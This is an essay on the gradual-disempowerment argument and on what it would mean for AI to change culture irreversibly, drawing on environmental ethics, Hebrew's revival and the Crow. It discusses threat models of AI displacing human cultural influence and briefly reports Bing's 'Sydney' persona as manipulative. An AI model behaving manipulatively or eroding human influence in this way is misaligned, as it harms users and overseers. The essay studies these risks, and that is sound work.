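# What irreversibility means for AI-driven cultural change

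## The claim that AI could change culture irreversibly

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems replace human participation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, contrast it with the scenario more common in AI safety, in which a powerful system abruptly takes control. In their account, companies, governments and households each give AI one more task because it is cheaper or better, and after enough of these choices people no longer control the societies they live in. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an existential catastrophe, a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, because they think the loss of influence could be "effectively irreversible".

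Irreversibility is harder to interpret for culture than for the economy or the state, where reversing a change could mean reopening a factory or reinstating a constitution. Cultures change constantly, with or without AI, and hardly anyone thinks that a language or a religion should return to its condition in 1900. Anyone who claims that AI could change culture irreversibly should therefore explain what reversing the change would involve.

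### Variants and their hosts

Culture, in this literature, means the beliefs, values, practices, art and media that people learn from one another. The Cultural Evolution Society's *what is cultural evolution* includes languages, norms, institutions, technology and anything else that passes between individuals through social learning rather than genes.

Researchers who study cultural evolution think of a culture as a stock of variants, which are alternative ways of doing or believing the same sort of thing. Suppose that two versions of a bedtime story circulate in a village. Parents find one easier to remember and children ask for it more often, so parents retell it more, and two generations later hardly anyone knows the other, though nobody planned this. Variants "compete" only in the sense that people have limited time and memory and spend more of it on some variants than on others. The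 Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that people learn from parents, teachers and peers, and tend to copy prestigious individuals and the majority.

Scholars disagree about how far the comparison with biology holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) reports an objection from Fracchia and Lewontin, who deny that culture contains anything like biological reproduction or natural selection, and who think that power relations and the particular histories of groups explain cultural change better. Most researchers in the field now use a weaker framework, in which they track how common each trait is in a population and ask why that changes. The worry about AI fits this framework too. It requires that some patterns spread further than others, and that the people who carry them influence which ones do.

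Richerson and Boyd define culture as information that individuals acquire "from other members of their species", a definition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls fairly typical. Read literally, this definition excludes a story that a child hears from an AI system, though the story becomes culture once she repeats it to a friend. This is a quirk of the definition, not a discovery about AI, but it shows how completely the theory took human hosts for granted.

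### From human hosts to AI systems

The cultural part of the disempowerment argument begins with that dependence. A custom, a creed or a song lasted only as long as living people remembered it and passed it on. If it killed or ruined its carriers, it tended to run out of them. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026), a workshop paper that builds on the argument, calls this a "weak but real guardrail" against the most destructive patterns. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that the economy, culture and the state stayed roughly in line with human preferences, even where nobody explicitly controlled them, because they needed human participation to function.

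Culture's dependence on human hosts was a weak guardrail against harm. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* (Zhang and Mace, 2021) cites an estimate that 10% of clans among New Guinea horticulturalists went extinct every 25 years. At that rate, correction would be very slow, with about a third of clans disappearing in a century. The process also didn't specifically remove practices that were bad for people. A clan could vanish because it lost a war, and its surviving members often joined the winners, so the culture ended even though many of its people survived. *Climate change adaptation and the back of the invisible hand* (Barrett and Armstrong, 2023) points to revenge cycles and increasingly burdensome displays of religious devotion. Such practices can leave everyone worse off and still persist, because anyone who drops out alone may fare even worse. Dependence on human hosts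 therefore ruled out practices that lost carriers faster than they gained new ones, but it allowed others that caused a great deal of misery.

AI could also replace people in making, choosing and passing on culture. Printing multiplied what people wrote, but people still did the writing, decided what was worth reading and talked about it afterwards. AI can make stories, images, music and commentary at lower cost than human authors, and tailor them to each person. It can choose which of them each person sees, as recommendation systems already do. And it can pass them on as a tutor, companion or partner in argument, in the kind of conversations through which people used to form their tastes and convictions with one another. Sahoo regards this last displacement as the most profound, which is understandable, since a person who watches only AI-made films can still discuss them with a neighbour.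 *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) likewise finds that AI takes part in generating, selecting and transmitting cultural traits, and notes that the systems' biases increasingly shape what they transmit.

If AI systems filled all of these roles, a pattern could spread without meeting the old minimum requirement that some person like it, remember it or benefit from it. According to the argument, speed makes this worse, because AI systems can produce and test variants much faster than a society learns to resist the harmful ones. Feedback also makes it worse, because AI-made material enters the data on which developers train later systems. Finally, the economic, cultural and political systems affect one another. Economic power shapes cultural narratives, and cultural shifts alter how people vote and what they buy, so a loss of human influence in one system can speed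 up the loss in the others.

It is unclear how much of this replacement has happened. Sahoo's own example is "Sydney", a volatile and manipulative persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. News articles and posts described it, and researchers later found that they could readily prompt other companies' models into similar behaviour. Sahoo interprets this as a cultural strain that spread through the training loop and not through people. But people did most of the spreading, since users coaxed the persona out, journalists wrote about it and readers shared the articles.

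*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, 2025) provides a cleaner case, using a cultural transmission experiment and a simulation. Human populations learned strategies that machines had discovered, taught them to others and kept them. This required, among other things, that people could learn and teach the strategies fairly easily and recognise their benefits. People still judged the strategies for themselves, and the change lasted because they found them useful. A lasting change that comes from AI therefore need not involve any loss of human influence.

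For the guardrail to disappear altogether, AI systems would have to sustain a culture among themselves. The nearest thing to a test is Moltbook, which *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) describes as a Reddit-style platform, launched in January 2026 and meant for AI agents only, although the number of humans present is disputed. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that agents there interacted constantly but hardly influenced one another. No lasting leaders emerged, and the agents had no shared memory of who or what had mattered on the site. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, reports that they did converge on the norms of particular communities and objected when others broke them. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the first study tested whether the content of an agent's posts moved towards what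 it had encountered, whereas the norms in *MoltNet* are conventions of interaction, which agents can adopt without a shared memory. Neither study found anything close to a culture that could outlast its human audience.

*Technohybridism* (2026) contrasts the idea of "machine culture", in which machines generate, transmit and select cultural variants, with the view of Farrell and colleagues that large models are cultural and social technologies, comparable to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. If that comparison is right, AI changes the conditions under which people make culture, but people still make it. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) accept the comparison in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, but still call the arrival of AI an evolutionary event whose consequences nobody can infer from how well the systems imitate us. This position seems safer,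 because people have often lost control of markets and bureaucracies, which are also human technologies.

The argument also involves two degrees of loss. Relative disempowerment is a loss of influence compared with AI. In culture, people would go on writing, singing and worshipping, perhaps with more leisure and better material, while having little influence on most of what gets made and chosen. Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure their own basic interests. The surrounding culture might then harm their health, their families or their ability to understand what is happening, and they could not stop it. A society could stay relatively disempowered for a long time and find it pleasant. Neither definition covers whether it could still regain its influence.

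### "Effectively irreversible"

Kulveit and colleagues write of an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence and of "permanent disempowerment". Fuller statements of the argument also contain the phrases "impossible to recover" and "irrecoverable loss of potential". The argument does not define these terms, and they are not equivalent. "Impossible" is absolute, whereas "effectively irreversible" means that somebody might in principle reverse the loss but that in practice nobody will. This leaves open who would have to try, with what means and for how long.

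The wording also changes as other writers adopt it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, applies "effectively irreversible" to a drift in which institutions gradually stop working for people, whereas the original applied the idea to a loss of influence. These claims differ because people could halt the drift without regaining influence, or regain influence and choose to let the drift continue.

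*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) comes closer to a definition. It says that permanent disempowerment requires humanity to permanently lose both its meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and any realistic mechanism for restoring that influence. Because of the second condition, people who have delegated a great deal to AI are not permanently disempowered if they still hold decision rights, have replacements available and keep institutions that can revise the arrangement. But the definition depends on what counts as "realistic", much as the earlier claim depended on what counts as "effectively". It also concerns influence in general, so it does not settle what people would have to recover in the case of culture, for which there are two quite different candidates.

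In one sense, a cultural change is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state of the culture, or a close enough likeness of it. Darwin had this sense in mind when he wrote, in a passage that Zhang and Mace quote, that a language once extinct never reappears. Irreversible loss in this sense is old and very common. People spoke an estimated 12,000 to 20,000 languages before agriculture spread and speak about 6,000 today, and linguists expect 90% of languages to be extinct or moribund by the end of the century if current rates continue. AI might add to such losses or speed them up. This definition is concrete, since one can check which texts, skills and speakers survive. Its weakness is that changes people made deliberately and have never regretted also count as losses.

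The other candidate is revision capacity, people's working ability to see alternatives to their culture, judge them, and change the culture accordingly. On this reading, a culture can change beyond recognition without anything irreversible happening, as long as its members could still change it in another direction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) supports this reading when it describes control, at the scale of humanity, as the collective capacity "to set and reset goals". A people that had set its goals once and could never reset them would have lost something even if the goals were good. But this loss might be hard to notice. Sahoo calls cultural disempowerment self-concealing, because culture forms the preferences by which people judge culture. This is partly right, but it can't be a full account, because every culture has shaped its members' preferences and many of them have revised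 it anyway.

### A country that hands over its storytelling

The difference is easier to see in an imagined country where people, including grandparents, teachers, novelists and television writers, at first tell nearly all the stories. Over the next thirty years, most of this work passes to AI systems. Parents are the first to use them, for bedtime stories in the local dialect that feature the child's own dog. Studios follow, then publishers. No law requires the change, and no company plans all of it. The stories are good, and many people say they are better than the old ones.

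By the thirtieth year, AI systems produce nine out of ten stories that people in the country hear, and these systems learn largely from earlier AI-generated stories. The national library still has every book and recording from before. A few hundred people write fiction, mostly for each other. Many young parents have never made up a story for a child and cannot recall anyone making one up for them.

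Now suppose that most citizens decide the country should go back. They could reprint the old books and broadcast the old series, but the children might not care for them. They could shut down the AI storytellers and train human ones, but these people would have grown up on AI plots and would probably reproduce them. Some citizens might say that the country has already gone back in the way that matters, because its people examined their habits, disliked them and resolved to change. Others would answer that this resolution means little when hardly anyone remembers how to tell a story. If most people had instead voted to keep the AI storytellers, it would be unclear whether they were still free to choose otherwise.

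## What it means to call a change irreversible

A useful definition of irreversibility has to apply to some changes but not all. If reversing a change meant undoing the past, the storytelling country couldn't reverse anything, because its thirty years with AI storytellers have happened and the people who grew up in them can't have another childhood. If any change that could eventually be undone counted as reversible, the country could reverse almost everything, given a few centuries, unlimited money and citizens who kept trying. *Irreversible Social Change* (Pols and Romijn, 2013), a conference paper on the ethics of lasting social harm, makes avoiding both extremes the first condition its definition has to meet.

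Whether a change counts as irreversible depends partly on how people describe it, as the legal scholar Sunstein pointed out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). A government that builds a highway in May can tear it up later, but it can't change what stood on the land in May. Any act is irreversible if described that narrowly. The same is true of "Children born in the twelfth year grew up on AI stories", which describes a past event. "Children here mostly hear AI stories" describes a condition, which might end and give way to an earlier one. A claim of irreversibility is therefore informative only if it concerns a condition.

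### Physics, medicine and economics

The word "irreversible" came to debates about society and the environment from other fields, where it has several meanings. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, the philosopher Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses. He holds that each applies in its own domain, and he asks whether each only describes a change or also partly evaluates it.

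The thermodynamic sense is the oldest of these in science. Kohl (2023), in *Irreversible Processes*, traces it to William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, who wrote in 1852 that friction dissipates mechanical energy and that nobody can fully restore it. In 1865 Rudolf Clausius introduced the term entropy, roughly a measure of how far energy has spread into forms that can no longer do work, and concluded that the entropy of the universe tends to a maximum. Anyone can reheat a cup of coffee that has gone cold, but the power station uses fuel to supply the heat, and the total entropy of coffee, kitchen and power station ends up higher than before. People can therefore restore the one thing they care about, but not everything at once. Since all real processes are irreversible in this sense, it can't be used to distinguish a cultural catastrophe from a trivial change.

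When doctors call nerve damage irreversible, they mean that the nerve won't heal by itself and that no available treatment will repair it. A new treatment could make that statement false. This medical sense usually assumes a healthy condition that the patient wants to return to. Cultures have no agreed equivalent, and citizens who disagree about whether the old storytelling was better will also disagree about whether the country has anything to recover from.

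In economics, an investment is irreversible to the extent that the investor can't get the money back. Advertising is one of Sunstein's examples. A bank deposit is reversible because the depositor can withdraw it. Office equipment falls in between because it resells for less than it cost. If a company buys computers for $1,000 each and could resell them for $600, it can recover three fifths of what it spent.

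Biology's idea of irreversibility may be closer to culture than any of these. In 1893 the palaeontologist Louis Dollo proposed that an organism cannot return, even partially, to a state its ancestors had passed through. He later added that even under identical conditions it would keep traces of the stages in between. Kohl reports that Stephen Jay Gould took this to mean that a return is very improbable, not impossible. New human authors in the storytelling country, raised on AI plots, would likewise keep traces of those plots.

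Kohl also notes, citing Manson, that talk of irreversibility in discussions of sustainability has little in common with the physical, medical or economic definitions. *More on Irreversibility and its Importance*, a blog post by the law scholar Ruhl (2007), suggests that people in those discussions usually mean that a disturbance has pushed a system so far off course that getting back to approximately the same course is very difficult. Ruhl wrote the post after conversations with Manson. In the worst cases, which he calls "high-resistance irreversibility", the effort of getting back may exceed a society's social and economic capacity. Ruhl insists that the term is neutral, because a society may be glad that it can't go back.

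### Lost flexibility and the loss of something unique

Sunstein argues that people who worry about irreversible environmental harm have two separate concerns, which he calls conceptions of irreversibility. One is lost flexibility. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher imagined a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could either preserve or open to logging. If the authorities preserve it, they can still log it in ten years, when they know more about its value, but logging it now rules out keeping it later. Logging is irreversible in this sense because it removes a choice that people might want once they are better informed. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open option value.

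The other conception is the loss of something unique. When a species dies out or a developer replaces a wild river with an artificial channel, many people feel that no substitute, however useful, would make up for the loss. Sunstein adds that a unique thing isn't infinitely valuable. People accept trade-offs about the things they love all the time, and will pay only so much to save a beach, but he argues that they don't value the beach the way they value the money. In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) also applies both conceptions to medicine and public health, including the overuse of antibiotics.

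The two conceptions lead to different conclusions when there is no uncertainty. Suppose the authorities knew that nobody would ever regret logging the forest. Waiting would then have no value, so the argument from flexibility would no longer apply. Someone who thought the forest unique could still say that the world had lost something when it was logged.

The uniqueness conception corresponds fairly well to the idea that a cultural change is irreversible when an earlier state can't be restored. The flexibility conception corresponds only loosely to the loss of revision capacity, because economists who study lost flexibility ask which choices remain and mostly assume that the chooser is still able to judge them. Arrow and Fisher's authorities may lose the option of keeping the forest, but they can still recognise a forest and decide whether they want one. Citizens who had lost their revision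 capacity might have every option formally open, with the old books in the library and no law against human storytellers, and still be unable to weigh them.

A loss also isn't serious just because it is permanent. Sunstein's example is a pulled wisdom tooth, which is gone for good but which hardly anyone mourns. He thinks that in much ordinary usage, irreversibility makes a grave harm worse but leaves a trivial one trivial. Precautions against one irreversible loss can also cause another. If the country had banned AI storytellers in the first year, children who spoke a small dialect might have grown up with no new stories in it, and nobody could have given them those years back.

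### A definition for social change

Pols and Romijn give the most exact definition of irreversible social change. They define irreversibility relative to a party, which can be one person, a community or all of humanity, and a change must meet three conditions to count as irreversible for that party.

For a change to be irreversible for a party, its effects must be likely to last for that party's lifetime or longer. For example, Tanzania's government granted foreign investors 99-year leases on farmland. A lease of that length will end within the country's lifetime, but not within the lifetime of a farmer who loses her fields to it. The condition works well for individuals, though it makes more changes irreversible for the old than for the young. It works less well for cultures, because they have no normal lifespan. If a change breaks up a community completely, the effects outlast the community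 by definition, even if former members could regroup within a few years.

The party must also lack the capacities and resources to undo the effects, and be unable to acquire them. A village without an engineer can't repair its dam today, but if it can hire one, the damage isn't irreversible for the village. This condition also explains how a new law can be irreversible for a citizen but reversible for the government that passed it.

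Finally, the change must destroy something that the party has reason to consider non-substitutable, or create something that it has reason to think has no functional equivalent. Whether a thing has a substitute depends on why people value it. *Evaluating irreversible social harms* (Pols and Romijn, 2017), a later revision of the argument, illustrates this with snail tongs. If a guest breaks them and buys new ones, the host has lost nothing that matters, because hardly anyone values snail tongs for themselves. But if someone cuts down a community's sacred grove, the community may reasonably refuse a newly planted one. A substitute also differs from compensation. A loaf of bread might compensate someone for losing a glass of water, but it won't quench their thirst.

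The part about creation is less clear. Pols and Romijn have in mind things like nuclear waste and unjust laws. But nuclear waste worries people because they can't get rid of it, which the first two conditions already cover, and it hardly matters whether anything else could perform its function. This is a gap for AI and culture, since much of the concern is about what AI systems add, such as new habits and tastes, as well as what disappears.

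The definition is also meant for cases where a change clearly departs from the status quo. If the last tigers are about to kill the last antelopes, one species will vanish whatever a bystander does, so irreversibility gives the bystander no reason to prefer either outcome. Culture rarely has a stable status quo. Some of the old bedtime stories would have disappeared over thirty years even without AI storytelling, so a fair account of what it destroyed would have to exclude them.

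A change is irreversible for someone, so Pols and Romijn distinguish local from universal irreversibility. A change is locally irreversible if some group can't undo it but a larger or more powerful party could. For example, a village may be unable to reverse large-scale deforestation that an international effort could reverse. A law against homosexuality may be irreversible for the minority it harms, although a later government could repeal it. Pols and Romijn want policymakers to treat such cases as seriously as permanent ones, since outside help that might never arrive doesn't improve anyone's position now. A change is universally irreversible if humanity as a whole couldn't meaningfully undo it. Pols and Romijn give the examples of the Greenland ice sheet melting and a language dying with its last speaker.

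The 2017 version treats reversibility as a scale. Between the extremes are points at which a change suddenly becomes much harder to undo, for instance where individuals can no longer manage it and a community has to step in. This version also replaces the reference to a lifetime with long-lasting effects. Both versions warn that some harms reduce a community's capacity to reverse other harms, and the later one gives the example of a lasting financial setback. After such a setback, the community may be unable to afford a repair it could easily have paid for a year earlier, so the same damage has become less reversible. Similarly, a country that had lost most of its storytellers might find it harder to undo a later change in its schools or television.

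### How researchers use the word

Researchers who write about irreversibility often don't define it. In a systematic review, *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) examined natural-science articles on environmental changes caused by people. They screened the full text of 996 articles and found 91 in which irreversibility or reversibility played a key part in the argument or results. Of these 91, 74.7% gave no explicit definition. Another 319 articles used the words only in passing, more than a third of them as part of a warning. The review left out work on combined social and ecological systems, so the figures don't measure how writers on culture use the term. But those writers have more reason to define it than scientists who study ice or carbon dioxide, because they have less to measure.

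Even careful definitions of irreversibility differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's fifth assessment defined a state as irreversible if natural recovery from it takes substantially longer than the change itself took. In the sixth assessment, recovery has to take substantially longer than the "time scale of interest". An ice field that melts over 300 years and would need another 300 to grow back is a reversible loss under the fifth assessment's definition. Under the sixth's, the loss is irreversible for a government that plans fifty years ahead, but reversible for someone whose interest extends over several millennia. Both definitions count only natural recovery, so they are hard to apply to culture, where any recovery is something people do.

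Buhr and colleagues found "irreversible" used in two senses. In the relative sense, a change cannot be reversed on a timescale that matters to people, such as a century, though it might reverse over a longer period. In the categorical sense, it can never be reversed. Some authors use both senses in one article. Rosier and colleagues, whose work is in the sample, call one kind of change "irreversible" and another "permanently irreversible", so they do not take "irreversible" alone to mean permanent.

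More strictly, a change is relatively irreversible if a given party can't undo it with given means within a given time, and categorically irreversible if no one can ever undo it by any means. By this standard, severe water pollution, one of the review's examples of categorical irreversibility, looks misplaced, since better technology or more money might clean the water. Even extinction is open to some dispute because, as Buhr and colleagues acknowledge, developers of "de-extinction" technologies say they will be able to overcome it.

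Universal irreversibility also differs from categorical irreversibility. Pols and Romijn call the loss of the Greenland ice sheet universally irreversible, yet they accept that it could be reversed given unlimited time and resources. Humanity as a whole is still a particular party with limited means. A categorical claim therefore has to cover every technology that people might ever invent, which makes it very hard to support. Such claims are most plausible where information has vanished. If everyone who knew a song has died and nobody wrote it down or recorded it, a later musician might compose the same tune by chance, but no one could tell that it was the same.

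### Six questions for any claim of irreversibility

Each of these accounts settles something that the others leave open. Together they suggest that a person who calls a cultural change irreversible should be able to answer six questions:

1. What has disappeared, described as a condition and not as an event?
2. For whom is the change irreversible?
3. By what means might someone undo it?
4. At what cost?
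5. Within what time?
6. By whose standard would the result count as the same?

In the storytelling country, the library still has all the old stories, but people have lost the habit of making up stories for children, and most of the audience for human fiction is gone. A mother who regrets this can still invent a story for her daughter, but she can't bring back a playground where the other children know such stories too. That part of the change is locally irreversible for her, even if the country could still reverse it.

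The means of reversing the change include a few hundred writers and everyone old enough to remember the earlier practice, but the number who remember it is shrinking. A parent who was thirty when the change began would be sixty after thirty years and could still teach it. After sixty years she would be ninety, if she were still alive. Delay alone therefore worsens the country's position, even if AI spreads no further.

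A shortage of storytellers needn't be the main obstacle to reversing the change. If 300 writers each taught ten people over two years, and all of them then did the same, the country would have 3,300 storytellers after two years and almost 400,000 after six. Many would be bad at it. Much of the burden would fall on children, who would have to listen to clumsy stories while the adults learned, and on parents, who would have to put up with the complaints. Whether the country could reverse the change would depend largely on how long people would tolerate this, which no one can tell from the number of surviving books or writers.

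Suppose that they did tolerate it, and that people again told nine out of ten stories, but with plots they had absorbed from AI systems. A statistician who counted human authors would report a full recovery, while a grandmother who remembered the old stories might recognise very little. Both could have all the facts right and still disagree about whether the country had reversed the change.

Pols and Romijn give the death of a language's last speaker as a plain example of universal irreversibility, but several things disappear at different times. Children stopped learning the language at home perhaps seventy years earlier, when the last parents gave up speaking it to them. Conversation between native speakers ended when the second-to-last speaker died. The last speaker's death ends the chance to ask a native speaker anything, such as whether an unfamiliar sentence sounds right or what a grandparent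 meant by a certain word.

That last loss is nearly categorical, since no later effort can produce an answer that nobody recorded. Whether the others can be reversed depends on what records survive. If linguists made many hours of recordings and a good grammar, descendants could learn the language over years of study and speak it to their children. If only a list of forty words remains, they couldn't, even with more money or time. Recording the speaker while she was alive would have taken little of either, so we can't judge how hard a loss is to undo by how hard it was to prevent.

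Even with good records, people can disagree about whether a revived language is the same language. A linguist might compare the learners' grammar and pronunciation with the recordings and conclude that they speak a different one. The learners might reply that it is their ancestors' language and that they are its speakers now. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, leaves room for such disputes. He counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state, or if what people can do "is not enough", and he adds that outsiders may never know whether it is enough. For a language, it isn't obvious who the outsiders are. The linguist may know more about how the last speaker talked than that speaker's great-grandchildren do, but the great-grandchildren may have a better claim to decide what counts as carrying on the language.

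## Restoring an earlier state of a culture

People can disagree about whether a revived language is the old one because a revival may bring back some parts of a language without the others. The same is true of whole cultures, so anyone who claims that people can or can't restore a culture has to say in what respects the earlier and later states should be alike. The main candidates are the culture's objects and texts, its members' skills and practices, what those practices meant to the people who lived by them, and unbroken transmission from person to person.

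### What a record can carry

Suppose the fishermen of an island stop building a certain kind of wooden boat. A museum keeps one boat, a full set of drawings, a film of the last builder at work and a long interview with him. Forty years after his death, some islanders want to bring the boats back.

A culture's objects and texts are easy to restore. Anyone can copy boat drawings, and if the museum holding the originals burns down, a copy will work just as well, at least for building boats.

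The skill is harder to recover, because the film shows the builder bending a plank but not how much resistance he felt before he stopped. A learner will break some planks finding that out. But she can tell when she has gone wrong, because the plank splits or the boat leaks, and with enough practice she may build boats that the last builder would have been happy to sail. Storytelling and dance offer fewer such checks. If she learned a dance from film and got the feeling of it slightly wrong, perhaps only someone who had danced it could tell her.

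On the island, a young man who launched his first boat also became eligible to marry. Anyone who reads the interview can understand this custom, but it existed only because families acted on it, at a time when a man with a boat could feed a household. If the islanders now work in hotels, a longer interview won't bring the custom back. A record can describe what a practice meant, but the practice will have that meaning again only if other people treat it that way.

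Finally, every builder had learned from an older one. This chain is unbroken as long as one old builder is alive and willing to teach. A record can name everyone in the chain but can't add anyone to it, so people who learn from the film start a new one. The new chain may eventually grow as long as the old one, but the gap between them will remain. This loss is categorical simply because the interruption has already happened.

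### Modern Hebrew

Hebrew is the best-known case of a revived language. It lost its last native speakers around the end of the second century and had none for some 1,700 years, though Jews still prayed, studied and wrote in it, and sometimes used it to talk to Jews from other countries. Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, a native speaker of Yiddish who became the most famous advocate of the revival, arrived in Palestine in 1881 and raised his son in Hebrew. Palestine's first Hebrew-language kindergarten opened in 1898. Zuckermann (2009), in *Hybridity versus Revivability*, cites a census from 1916–18 in which 61.9% of Ashkenazic children in Palestine spoke Hebrew but only 28.5% of Ashkenazic adults did. Today it is the mother tongue of most Israeli Jews.

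The linguist Zuckermann argues that revived Hebrew is a hybrid, which he calls "Israeli", with mostly Hebrew forms but many European patterns. For example, Israelis greet each other with *má nishmà*, literally "what does one hear?" The words are Hebrew, but the phrase translates a Yiddish greeting that also has close equivalents in Russian and Polish. Biblical Hebrew could omit the linking word, as in "our Lord one" for "our Lord is one", but modern speakers need one in "money is not everything", as Yiddish speakers do. The revivalists wanted to sound Semitic, but Zuckermann finds that they and their successors mostly kept the sounds of Yiddish.

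He argues that Hebrew's revivers wanted pure Hebrew and didn't get it, even though few revivals will ever have such determined supporters or so many texts. He doesn't claim that every revived language must be a hybrid. He also thinks that the first speakers influence a revived language far more than later ones do. By his account, several hundred Russian speakers at the start influenced the language more than the million who arrived at the end of the twentieth century, and the result would have been much more Semitic if Arabic-speaking Jews from Morocco had led the revival. If something similar holds for stories, the few hundred writers who began the retraining in the storytelling country would shape its new fiction more than the hundreds of thousands who learned from them.

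Hillel Halkin, writing as Philologos in The Forward's *Hebrew vs. Israeli*, objected that modern Hebrew is no less Hebrew than the heavily Yiddishized Hebrew of Hasidic literature. He wrote that even the least educated Israeli understands every word of the opening verse of Isaiah, whereas a modern English speaker can't make sense of a single line of *Beowulf*, and nobody wants to rename English. That verse is a slightly easy test, since it consists largely of names, and Zuckermann and Holzman (2014) maintain in *Let my people know!* that Israeli schools fail to teach most students to understand the language of the Hebrew Bible. The comparison with English is still useful because it shows that unbroken transmission is neither necessary nor sufficient for a language to stay close to its earlier form. English passed from parents to children without a break and changed beyond recognition, while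 Hebrew changed relatively little, partly, as Halkin points out, because nobody was speaking it.

Halkin also accused Zuckermann of a political agenda. Zuckermann denied this in a reply in The Forward. He agreed that Hebrew had partly revived, but said that, unlike Halkin, he also recognised a continuity with the revivalists' Yiddish.

Linguists have since made the disagreement more precise. In *Is Modern Hebrew Standard Average European?*, Zeldes compares modern Hebrew with the features typologists consider typical of European languages and finds it quite far from the European type on most of them. This is compatible with much of what Zuckermann says, because Hebrew could have moved from its biblical form towards Yiddish and still be far from Yiddish.

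The more radical opponents of the traditional view hold that modern Hebrew is a creole, with a grammar from Yiddish and other contact languages and only its vocabulary from Hebrew. Doron (2016), in the introduction to a collection on Hebrew syntax, explains that this can be tested, because if Hebrew supplied only the words, the contact languages alone should explain every new construction. The collection's contributors found instead that many new constructions alter older Hebrew ones. For example, older Hebrew expressed "I have the book" roughly as "there is to me the book", with the book as the grammatical subject, but modern speakers often mark the book as an object. In Slavic languages, the missing thing takes a special case in negative sentences. Yiddish speakers had adopted a version of this, and when they learned Hebrew, they extended it to positive sentences. The result matches neither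 Slavic nor Yiddish, and it modifies a construction that goes back to the Bible.

Doron concludes that people did transmit Hebrew, though imperfectly. Its first modern speakers had all learned it as a second language, with no native speakers to correct them, and their children learned it from them. She and Zuckermann therefore agree that there was a period without native speakers and that much of the European influence is real. Part of their remaining dispute is about whether the modern language should be called Hebrew. Counting its similarities to classical Hebrew won't resolve that dispute. Reshef (2020), in *Historical Continuity in the Emergence of Modern Hebrew*, argues that a feature may resemble classical Hebrew without continuing it, and may look different without reflecting a real change.

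The revival of Hebrew can be described in the same terms as the island boats. The texts had never disappeared, and people began speaking Hebrew at home again, though with a changed grammar. Its meaning to them changed a great deal, since they now used it for quarrels and shopping as well as prayer. The revival did not undo the break in the chain of native speakers. Even so, people returned to everyday use a language that no one had learned from a parent for seventeen centuries, which should make anyone cautious about predicting that a cultural practice will never return.

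### When an act stops making sense

People who revive a language can use it straight away, because they still have things to tell one another, but some practices need a setting that no longer exists. *Radical Hope* (Lear, 2006), a philosophical study of cultural collapse, discusses the Crow, a people of the western United States who lived by hunting buffalo and fought their neighbours over hunting territory. Near the end of the nineteenth century, they gave up this life under pressure from the American authorities and moved onto a reservation. Many years later their chief, Plenty Coups, said of the buffalo's disappearance, "After this nothing happened."

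*A Different Kind of Courage* (Taylor, 2007), a review of Lear's book, describes his argument that some acts became literally impossible for the Crow. A Crow warrior won honour by "counting coups", above all by planting a stick in the ground in front of an enemy and defending it to the death. This forced the enemy to recognise a boundary, which the nomadic Crow had to re-establish wherever they went. On the reservation, where there was no intertribal war, a warrior could neither succeed nor fail at defending his stick, because nothing he did would count as trying.

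To show the difference, Lear imagines a customer who orders a buffalo burger and learns that someone has killed the last buffalo. The customer can't have the burger, but he has still ordered one. In a future without restaurants, nobody could even order one. The Crow lost counting coups in this second way. A museum could keep the sticks, and a young man could learn the movements from a good description, but Lear thinks the performance would now be "a somewhat pathetic expression of nostalgia".

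Taylor explains why such a loss is hard to appreciate from inside a modern society. A violinist whose whole musical world vanished would suffer terribly, but she could still be a wife, a churchgoer or a political activist, because none of these depends much on the violin. Among the Crow, war was part of how parents named their children, how women danced and what people prayed for. Taylor asks what it means to be a father if you can't hand on the skills of a warrior. How serious it is to lose a practice therefore depends on how much of the rest of life relied on it, which a list of lost practices would not show.

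In *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope* (2009), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus writes that Lear wavers between a way of life becoming impossible and its becoming unintelligible, so that people can no longer imagine it even in retrospect. Lear replies in *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman* (2009) that the Crow lost practical intelligibility, which critics overlook when they treat the problem as one of theoretical understanding. His reply seems right for the coup stick, since any reader of his book can understand what counting coups was, but no one can sensibly consider doing it tomorrow.

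The historical evidence is weaker than the philosophical argument. Toole, who examines Lear's use of it, notes that Plenty Coups told his story through a translator, a few years before his death in 1932. Plenty Coups may have been describing only grief. If so, Lear has misread him, but the point about coups still holds, because it depends on what the act required, not on what he meant by four words.

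According to Voget's *The Shoshoni-Crow Sun Dance*, the Crow abandoned their own Sun Dance around 1875. In 1941 some of them sought out Sun Dance leaders among the Wind River Shoshone and adopted the Shoshone ceremony under the direction of one of those leaders. An anthropologist quoted by Taylor reported that the old Crow dance had been a prayer for revenge, and by 1941 the Crow had no enemy tribe to take revenge on. Voget describes the adoption of the Shoshone ceremony as a catalyst for the reassertion of Crow identity, though an outsider who compared the two ceremonies might call it a replacement.

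Plenty Coups had reported a dream that foretold the end of the old life and advised his people to learn by watching others, as the chickadee does. The "radical hope" of Lear's title is the hope that something good will come, even though those who hope lack the concepts to say what it would be, rather than a hope of restoring the old life. Plenty Coups urged young people to go to university and led delegations to Washington that helped the Crow keep large territories, but none of this brought back a world in which anyone could count a coup. The Sioux leader Sitting Bull thought such cooperation dishonourable. Taylor judges Plenty Coups the more realistic of the two.

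### Originals and copies

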